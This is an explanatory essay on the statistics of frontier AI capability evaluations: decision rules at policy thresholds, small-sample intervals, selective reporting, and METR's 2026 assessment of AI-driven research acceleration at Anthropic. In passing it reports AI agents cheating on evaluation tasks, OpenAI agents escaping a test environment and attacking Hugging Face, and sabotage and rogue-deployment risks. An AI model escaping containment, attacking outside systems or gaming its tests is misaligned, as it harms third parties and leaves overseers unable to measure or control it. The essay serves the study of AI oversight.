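Suppose an agent always fails one task in 100 and always passes the rest. A band of 30 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none of the tasks that the agent fails, in which case the agent gets a perfect score no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the runs. With 300 tasks, that chance falls to 5%.

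The tasks have to be diverse for the same reason. Three hundred variants of ten problems might not include the kind of situation that makes the agent fail in real use.

Even a 300-task test gives a fairly rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If the agent fails three tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 97.1% to 99.8%. An agent at the lower end fails about 14 times as often as one at the upper end. The chance of completing 100 unchecked tasks without a failure would be 5% at the lower end and 81% at the upper end.

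METR adds that the share of faulty tasks must be far below 1%. If 1% of tasks were faulty, an agent that really fails 1% of the time would appear to fail about 2% of the time.

If each band covered one doubling of task length, the five bands between one hour and 32 hours would together need 1,500 tasks, more than six times as many as METR's January suite.

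## Placing a system above or below a threshold

A test produces an estimate and an interval, which the evaluator must use to decide whether the system is above or below the policy's threshold. If the interval contains the threshold, the decision depends on whether the evaluator compares the threshold with the estimate, the lower end of the interval, or the upper end.

### Three decision rules

Under the *point-estimate rule*, a system counts as above the threshold if its score is above it. Under the *lower-bound rule*, it counts as above only if the bottom of its interval is above the threshold. Under the *upper-bound rule*, it counts as above unless the top of its interval is below the threshold. The table applies the rules to four agents on a suite of 30 tasks, with the threshold at a 50% success rate.

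| Score | 95% interval | Lower-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10–40% | Below | Below | Below |
| 45% | 27–63% | Below | Below | Above |
| 55% | 37–73% | Below | Above | Above |
| 75% | 60–90% | Above | Above | Above |

The rules agree on very weak and very strong agents. In between, two evaluators with the same data can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. A recent estimate fell in this middle range. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which falls within that interval.

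The choice of rule affects when a model counts as above a time-horizon threshold. If the interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, the upper-bound rule places a model above the threshold once its estimate reaches half the threshold, while the lower-bound rule does so only once the estimate reaches twice the threshold. These points are two doublings apart, or about seven months at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months.

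### The burden of proof

A statistical test starts from an assumption and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely if the assumption were true. The upper-bound rule in effect assumes that the system is dangerous, meaning that its true success rate is at or above the threshold, so anyone who wants to treat the system as safe has to produce evidence against that assumption. The lower-bound rule assumes the opposite, so anyone who wants stronger safeguards has to produce the evidence.

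The next table gives the chance that each rule puts an agent above a 50% threshold when the agent attempts 30 randomly chosen tasks once each.

| True success rate | Lower-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | 2% | 41% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 2% | 57% | 98% |
| 60% | 18% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The upper-bound rule almost never misses an agent that has crossed the threshold, but it raises a false alarm in 41% of tests on an agent whose true rate is 20 points below it. The lower-bound rule rarely raises false alarms, but it misses an agent with a true rate of 70% in 41% of tests. The 2% limit on the error that each rule guards against comes from the convention of using 95% intervals. A policy could set a different limit based on how much harm each error would do.

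The rules also give developers different incentives for how much to test. An agent that passes all five tasks in a five-task test has an exact 95% interval of 48% to 100%, so the lower-bound rule can never place it above a 50% threshold. A developer under that rule could avoid the stronger safeguards by testing very little. Under the upper-bound rule, a five-task test can never place a model below that threshold, so a developer who wants to avoid unnecessary precautions has to run a larger test.

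### An agent exactly at the threshold

An agent whose true rate is exactly 50% is about equally likely to score above or below 50%. The point-estimate rule therefore misclassifies it about half the time, however many tasks the evaluator uses. (The table has 57% instead of 50% because a score of exactly 15 out of 30 counts as meeting the threshold.)

Adding tasks reduces misclassification only for agents further from the threshold. With a 50% threshold and 30 tasks, the point-estimate rule is wrong more than 10% of the time for true success rates between about 38% and 62%. With 3,000 tasks, that band narrows to about 49% to 51%. Misclassifying an agent in the narrower band means misjudging its success rate by only about one percentage point, while a mistake in the wider band can mean misjudging it by 12.

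Horizon estimates have a similar band. If the interval extends a factor of two either side of the estimate, the point-estimate rule is wrong more than 10% of the time for true horizons between about 0.64 and 1.57 times the threshold. If the horizons of leading models double every 3.6 months, those models would take nearly five months to pass through this band.

### What zero successes rule out

An agent that never succeeds scores 0%, but its true rate may be well above that. If the true rate is *p*, then *n* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures leave credible:

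*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is a *one-sided* 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side that matters here.

| Runs, all failures | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten failed runs provide little evidence about a danger that requires only one success. If the true success rate is 26%, ten more runs would include at least one success 95% of the time. Even at a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%.

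The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, on two projects that METR estimated would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. The model made five attempts at each project, three of them with an earlier checkpoint, and failed every time. If those ten runs were independent, they would rule out a success rate above 26%.

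The failures are much weaker evidence than failures on ten different tasks would be, because they cover only two tasks. An agent that always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third and passes the rest half the time has a true success rate of 50%. It would fail all ten runs about 0.1% of the time if each run were on a different task, 12% of the time with five runs at each of two tasks, and 33% of the time with ten runs at a single task. METR used the failures mainly to check that the model resembled GPT-5, which had also failed every attempt.

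A standard formula converts repeated runs of the same task into an equivalent number of independent runs. It divides the total number of runs by 1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*, where *K* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the between-task share of the variance. For the agent just described, *ρ* is two thirds, so 300 runs are equivalent to about 69 independent runs if they cover 50 tasks, and to 1.5 if they cover one. An evaluator needs about 300 different tasks to exclude success rates above 1% across a category of work.

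### Intervals on small suites

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor when there are few tasks and the score is near 0% or 100%. An agent that fails all ten of its tasks gets an interval from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that it can never succeed. A bootstrap gives the same interval, because resampling from ten failures produces only failures.

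Measurement error can hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a policy sets a threshold at a 10% success rate, and an agent's true rate is exactly 10%. On 30 tasks, the agent will pass one or none 18% of the time. Even one pass gives a normal interval with an upper end of 9.8%, which clears the agent under the upper-bound rule. The rate of wrongful clearance is therefore about seven times the intended 2.5%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval extends to 17% for one pass and 12% for none, so neither result would clear the agent.

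In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against the approximation. Every set of long tasks discussed so far is well below that size.

### Testing several versions and reporting one

Developers save many checkpoints during training and can test each with several scaffolds. If they report only one result, their choice of result can bias the verdict. Suppose five equally capable checkpoints each attempt the same 30 tasks once. If each checkpoint has an even chance of passing ten of the tasks and its results on the rest are certain, luck gives each score a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. On average, the best of the five scores will be about six points too high and the worst about six points too low.

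Reporting the best score makes a false positive more likely, and reporting the worst makes a false negative more likely. A developer that keeps testing until one version falls below the threshold will also understate the risk. If the true rate is exactly at the threshold and every test uses fresh tasks, a developer using the point-estimate rule will clear at least one of five versions 97% of the time. Under the upper-bound rule, the chance rises from 2.5% for one test to 12% for five.

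Some differences between set-ups are real, however. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's. An evaluator who averaged the two would understate what the model can do. Choosing the scaffold on separate practice tasks, as METR does, avoids both this error and the bias from picking a scaffold that scored well by luck.

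METR's report also gives an extreme case of selection. METR took the best result on each task from any agent it had tested and calculated the horizon of an imaginary "composite" agent with those results. The horizon was about 10 hours, or more than 15 once METR removed seven possibly faulty tasks. METR created the composite to check that the suite could register higher scores, and notes that much of its performance comes from selecting whichever agent was luckiest on each task.

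### What company policies do with inconclusive evidence

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put the burden of proof on the company. The October 2024 version required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The May 2025 version let the company keep its existing safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This works like an upper-bound rule with an extra margin, although the policy gave no number for the margin. The original 2023 policy used a sixfold buffer, which Anthropic dropped because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure.

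As models improved, it became harder to show that they were below a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for research automation, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. The determination therefore mattered less, because Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

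Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Under it, a model crosses the research-automation threshold if the company determines that it has. One way to cross the threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, but it only has to be plausible that AI caused much of it. The policy has no rule for an estimate whose interval contains the doubling. In practice, doubt can leave a model below the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 places the model there, "though this assessment is uncertain".

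Another threshold in the same policy is closer to an upper-bound rule. It applies to AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets once it is plausible that they could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a catastrophe. By contrast, when Anthropic is ahead, doubt about competitors favours continuing development, because the policy's commitment to delay applies only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model.

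OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities, with levels called High and Critical. OpenAI has acted before settling whether a model had reached a level. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cited preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity as one reason for OpenAI's urgent work on stronger safeguards. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the level. The new monitoring that came with acting early had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

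An earlier dispute was about whether OpenAI had to show that its models were below the Critical level, or whether someone had to show that they had reached it. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that OpenAI owed the public an explanation if this did not count as Critical. Fortune also reports the view that someone might first have to demonstrate a more severe kind of exploit.

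One test of the Critical level for self-improvement is a fivefold acceleration between model generations, sustained for several months. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before this test is met. That assumes "several months" means about seven, but even if it means three, the total is still 15 months' worth. Requiring sustained evidence is in effect a strict lower-bound rule. The post proposes that developers halt when METR's 50% horizon reaches two months. Recent models can manage about a working week, and two months is about eight times that, so evaluators would need much longer tasks to measure it.

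OpenAI has since added a requirement that does not depend on capability levels alone. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Because the model has to pass, it presumably stays at its current stage if the evidence is inconclusive.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level, to flag a model that could reach that level before the next round of tests. The margin between the two has to cover both measurement error and progress between tests. If a horizon estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, the next test is three months away and horizons double every 3.6 months, the alert threshold should be a little over a quarter of the critical horizon.

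### How METR ruled out danger from GPT-5

In August 2025 METR assessed whether GPT-5 could automate AI research or replicate on its own. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and concluded that both were very unlikely. The conclusion also covered future models if they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3. On METR's figures at the time, another improvement of that size would have given a horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes.

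METR later saw a circularity in this margin. A promise that future models are safe if they improve only a little does not help a reader who wants to know how much they will improve. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR therefore set a period of six months instead and calculated how far OpenAI's models might get:

1. It redrew its data many times, and each time estimated both the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons.
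2. It projected each horizon forward from a date 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI had already had a similar model internally.
3. It took the horizon that 97.5% of the projections stayed below.

The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other ways of calculating it would give less than 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours was too short for either danger. This is an upper-bound rule with a wide margin, because 20 hours was more than seven times the model's estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

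METR set its threshold for research automation at making researchers more than ten times as fast. Researchers who check all of an agent's code cannot reach that speed if checking and correcting it takes more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves. An agent that fails half of its 20-hour tasks needs a lot of checking. METR also expected agents to do worse in real work than on its tasks, especially when someone is trying to stop them.

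The margin was smaller under more generous scoring. When METR counted cheating runs as successes and removed the seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper end of 17.4 hours. METR did not project this version forward, but with a seven-month doubling time, six months of progress would take the upper end to about 31 hours, well past 20. METR had good reasons to reject this scoring, because the cheating was unambiguous and METR had looked for faulty tasks only among the failures. Its confidence in the 20-hour limit also rested partly on confidential information from OpenAI, and it did not independently verify the company's assurances.

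The 20-hour limit was an estimate for OpenAI's models on METR's older task suite, and it assumed no major breakthrough. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on the newer suite. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) dropped the argument based on a horizon limit and relied instead on METR's judgment that agents could not yet sustain a large rogue deployment. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

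## Anthropic's twofold speed-up threshold in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for research automation is about how fast its models improve, so a single model's score cannot show whether the company has crossed it. In 2026 the estimated speed-up came very close to the threshold, and Anthropic, METR and outside readers classified it differently. Their disagreement came from noise in the data, different ideas of what counts as a doubling, and how much Anthropic disclosed to the public.

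### What the threshold asks

The policy's threshold depends on whether Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with AI plausibly causing much of that doubling. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez describes this as two years of progress in one. How much progress counts as a year's worth depends on the baseline, the earlier period used to define the normal pace. METR used March 2024 to October 2025.

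METR calls the twofold speed-up Anthropic's "early warning" threshold, while the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* call it the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Both names appear to mean the same doubling. It works as an early warning because progress could double while people still direct the research and AI only assists them. By that point, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development.

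### Asking the staff

Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of the company's weaker models, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6.

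In its May review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR criticised the small number of respondents, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers.

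METR agreed that the risk was very low because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. It would probably have rejected that conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an updated version that covers the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR still found the case inadequate.

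The wording of a survey question can determine whether the result meets a twofold threshold. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The speed estimate is clearly above the threshold, while the value estimate at most reaches it.

Neither question measures the pace of AI progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain is not the same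 as the company's.

If half of a research project's time is spent on work that AI can speed up and the other half on waiting for experiments to finish, making the first half 12 times faster makes the whole project only 1.85 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar complaint about an earlier survey, in which staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive. It describes the survey as "mostly capturing vibes". It adds that Anthropic's position could be read to mean that overall progress would double only when the survey figure reached 40, and it asks the company to publish its reasoning or have outsiders review it.

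Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but measures something different. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, doubling a researcher's output does not necessarily double the rate at which models improve.

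### From "less than a factor of 2" to 1.9

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. One reason, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that the tests no longer showed the models' limits. The case for being below the threshold therefore relied more on estimates of the speed-up.

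Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI. Higher figures followed over the next three months.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the figure | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2 |
| 22 September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
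| By early November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |

The figures in the table are not repeated measurements of the same thing, so their rise from month to month does not necessarily mean that the speed-up grew. "At least 1.5" is a lower limit and is compatible with all the later figures. Infobae and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, both report that the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding data on unreleased models.

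### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published two documents on 5 November. One reviews the August risk report, and the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates the speed-up.

Four METR researchers worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to the benchmark scores of unreleased models, training and computing figures, records of merged code, internal surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring research acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

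The main public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. METR's overall judgment, based on all its evidence, was that models were improving on well-specified tasks at "around twice" the earlier rate, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3. METR did not calculate this range from data or attach a percentage to it, though news reports and blogs often present it as another confidence interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared METR's overall judgment.

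An estimate of 1.9 is a poor basis for deciding whether the true speed-up is above 2. The published interval corresponds to a standard error of about 16%, and 1.9 is 5% below the threshold. If the true speed-up were exactly 2, an estimate of 1.9 or lower would occur more than a third of the time. The interval would have to be about six times narrower to exclude 2. That would take nearly 40 times as much data, and Anthropic does not train models nearly fast enough to supply it. This result would count as a crossing under only one of the decision rules in the previous section, the upper-bound rule.

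### The baseline and the newest models

The speed-up is the recent rate of progress divided by a baseline rate, so an error in the baseline matters as much as an error in recent progress. If the baseline rate were 5% lower, the same recent progress would give a speed-up of exactly 2. METR warns that the baseline may instead be too low, because progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace is 25% faster than METR's baseline, the speed-up is only about 1.5.

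When an analyst splits the comparison at a date because the line seems to bend there, chance variation makes the bend look sharper than it is. October 2025 has some independent support as a split date because, according to Rodriguez, Claude became able to write code on its own for hours around then.

Unreleased models have a large influence on the measured speed-up because they are the most recent points on the trend line. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period and by 19 afterwards, and the later line is fitted to five models spaced evenly over a year. If the last model's score is one point too high, the speed-up rises from 1.90 to 1.98. METR's data included three recent internal models (Models 2, 3 and 4), whose training finished between July and October.

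Including these models makes sense because Anthropic's researchers use them, but nobody outside the company can test them. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, so it cannot be used to check the scores of these models.

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that when Ord sets that jump aside, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the example above, five of the 19 points would then come from the jump and 14 from steady improvement.

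METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That does not quite answer Ord, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still reach the models in large steps. A better test is whether models after Mythos improved at the old pace, as they should if Mythos was a one-off jump. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, but argues that the internal models do not.

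METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out particular models. Nearly every version gave a speed-up of around two. These checks make it unlikely that the acceleration is an artefact of one method, but they can't establish whether the speed-up is above or below two.

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own past ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its earlier models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. In either case, part of the 1.9-fold speed-up would not be a lasting increase in the pace of research. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

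All these estimates use tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The index can also miss progress. METR notes that mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez lists hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers, but none of these explains why the faster pace has lasted.

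AI's share of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's August statement compared its pace of research with what it would be without AI, while METR's main estimate compared the present pace with the past pace, whatever the cause. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, and the pace with AI would be about 1.6 times that. For AI alone to double the pace at the same share, the total speed-up would have to be about 2.7.

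The same data can therefore give 1.9 or 1.6, and further testing would not show which number to compare with the threshold. The policy's wording supports using 1.9, since the threshold is an overall doubling and AI need only plausibly have caused much of it.

### The models of July

METR's review of the August report could judge the July models a low risk and still find it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold, because the threshold concerns speed. Research can go twice as fast while people still make the important decisions. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

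METR saw both the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez reports that the public version put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's unpublished data.

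If her figure is right, the public statement was literally true but left out the most important fact, that the estimate was 1.5% below the threshold. A reader could reasonably have taken "less than a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. If the private figure was about as uncertain as METR's October estimate, a true speed-up of 2 would produce a result of 1.97 or lower nearly half the time. In that case, Anthropic had almost no statistical basis for saying which side of the threshold it was on, and publishing the number with its interval would have made this obvious.

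The October estimate of 1.9 is below 1.97, but the difference is much too small to suggest that progress slowed over the summer.

### Crossing on expectation

Cotra read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. METR's review was more cautious, but it covered models from mid-July, while the assessment described the company's pace in October. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so someone who thinks the pace is still rising can agree with Cotra even if they estimate the current speed-up at just under twofold.

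Anthropic soon reached the same conclusion. Zinner traces the wording through the filings Anthropic made as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 2 November, three days before METR published, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that the determination did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

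The system card that placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold came out one day before that second filing. Zinner points out that they can both be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Someone who read only one of them would have thought Anthropic was below its threshold if they read the system card, or above it if they read the filing. Playtech's account suggests that the change reflected a reassessment of future risks, not necessarily a recent technical discovery.

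Whether to count expected progress is a matter of definition, but the choice changes which errors matter. Noise in past benchmark scores can distort the measurement of an observed doubling, while a forecast of a doubling can be wrong because of anything that might speed up or slow down research in the coming months. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

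The determination had few visible consequences at first. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check the delay. It also notes that a filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The article maintains that this is the same delay. If so, Anthropic chose it before determining that the threshold was met.

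### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's documents. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

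The redactions both limit and distort the public argument. Critics such as Ord can examine only the benchmark trend, but Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, says that the trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says that the hidden evidence made it take the twofold finding more seriously. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm the finding, or refute it by showing that the trend is weak. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate is also missing.

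Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. But publication would have let others test the choices of baseline, break date and models, each of which can move the estimate across the twofold threshold.

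METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to models and let it use them for free. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. One sceptic of a coming intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who believes the threshold has been crossed, also wants far more concrete evidence made public.

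On the day METR published, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace of progress and where it stands against its policy. Others could check the classification only if the report gave the baseline rate, the unreleased models' scores and the uncertainty in the comparison.

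## How unequal costs change the decision

Every rule for placing a system above or below a threshold treats some errors as worse than others, usually without a figure for how much worse. A developer that can roughly estimate how bad each error would be can calculate how likely it must be that the system has crossed the threshold before stronger safeguards are worthwhile. If a missed capability does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, that probability also depends on when the next test will take place.

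### The cutoff

Let *p* be the probability that a system has crossed the threshold. A developer that treats the system as below the threshold is wrong with probability *p* and then bears the cost of a false negative, *C*_FN. A developer that treats it as above is wrong with probability 1 − *p* and bears the cost of a false positive, *C*_FP. Treating the system as above is cheaper on average when *p* × *C*_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, which is the same as

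*p* > *C*_FP/(*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a false negative is five times as bad as a false positive, the cutoff is one in six, or about 17%.

The cost of a false positive is the cost of the unneeded safeguards. The cost of a false negative includes only the harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus what those safeguards would have cost.

### From an interval to a probability

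The formula requires the probability that this particular system is above the threshold, which a confidence interval doesn't provide. To calculate it, an evaluator has to start with a *prior*, a judgment of how plausible each horizon was before the test, and use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the results.

The simplest prior treats every doubling as equally likely, so a horizon between 5 and 10 hours is as plausible as one between 20 and 40. If the measurement error is also normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, then so is the horizon, which means it has a *lognormal* distribution. The middle 95% of that distribution is the same as the 95% confidence interval. People who read the interval as a range of probable values are making these assumptions, often without noticing.

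On this reading, the upper-bound rule described earlier treats a system as above the threshold unless the probability that it has crossed is under 2.5%. That cutoff is right if a false negative is 39 times as bad as a false positive. The lower-bound rule is right if a false positive is 39 times as bad as a false negative, and the point-estimate rule is right if the two errors are equally bad.

### A worked example

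The threshold and costs in this example are invented. Suppose a model's 50% horizon has a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and the threshold is 40 hours.

1. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the interval is √(8.5 × 55), or 21.6 hours.
2. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is log(55/8.5)/3.92, or 0.476.
3. The threshold is log(40/21.6)/0.476, or 1.29 standard deviations above the middle.
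4. A normal distribution has 9.8% of its probability beyond that point, so the model has a 9.8% chance of being above the threshold.

If the interval were half as wide on the logarithmic scale, it would run from about 14 to 34 hours. The threshold would then be 2.58 standard deviations above its middle, and the probability would be 0.5%.

Suppose a false negative initially costs five times as much as a false positive, and its cost doubles every four months until the next test reveals the mistake.

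| Time until the next test | Cost of a false negative, in false positives | Cutoff | Verdict at 9.8% | Verdict at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7.1 | 12.4% | Below | Below |
| 4 months | 10 | 9.1% | Above | Below |
| 12 months | 40 | 2.4% | Above | Below |

With the wider interval, the developer should treat the model as above the threshold if the next test is a year away, and as below it if the next test is two months away. The decision changes when the wait is about three and a half months. With the narrower interval, it changes at 21 months. Both intervals have the same midpoint, so changing either the width or the date of the next test can change the decision.

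The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, which is 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Even if the estimate of 21.6 hours is exactly right, leading models would reach the 40-hour threshold in about three and a half months at that rate, so a developer that tests once a year would probably have a successor above the threshold long before the next test.

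### How the prior changes the verdict

An evaluator often knows something about a model before testing its time horizon. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the statistics blogger abstatisticalconsulting used Claude Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict a horizon of 40.3 hours. The prediction was for the version launched on 7 April, but METR had tested an earlier one.

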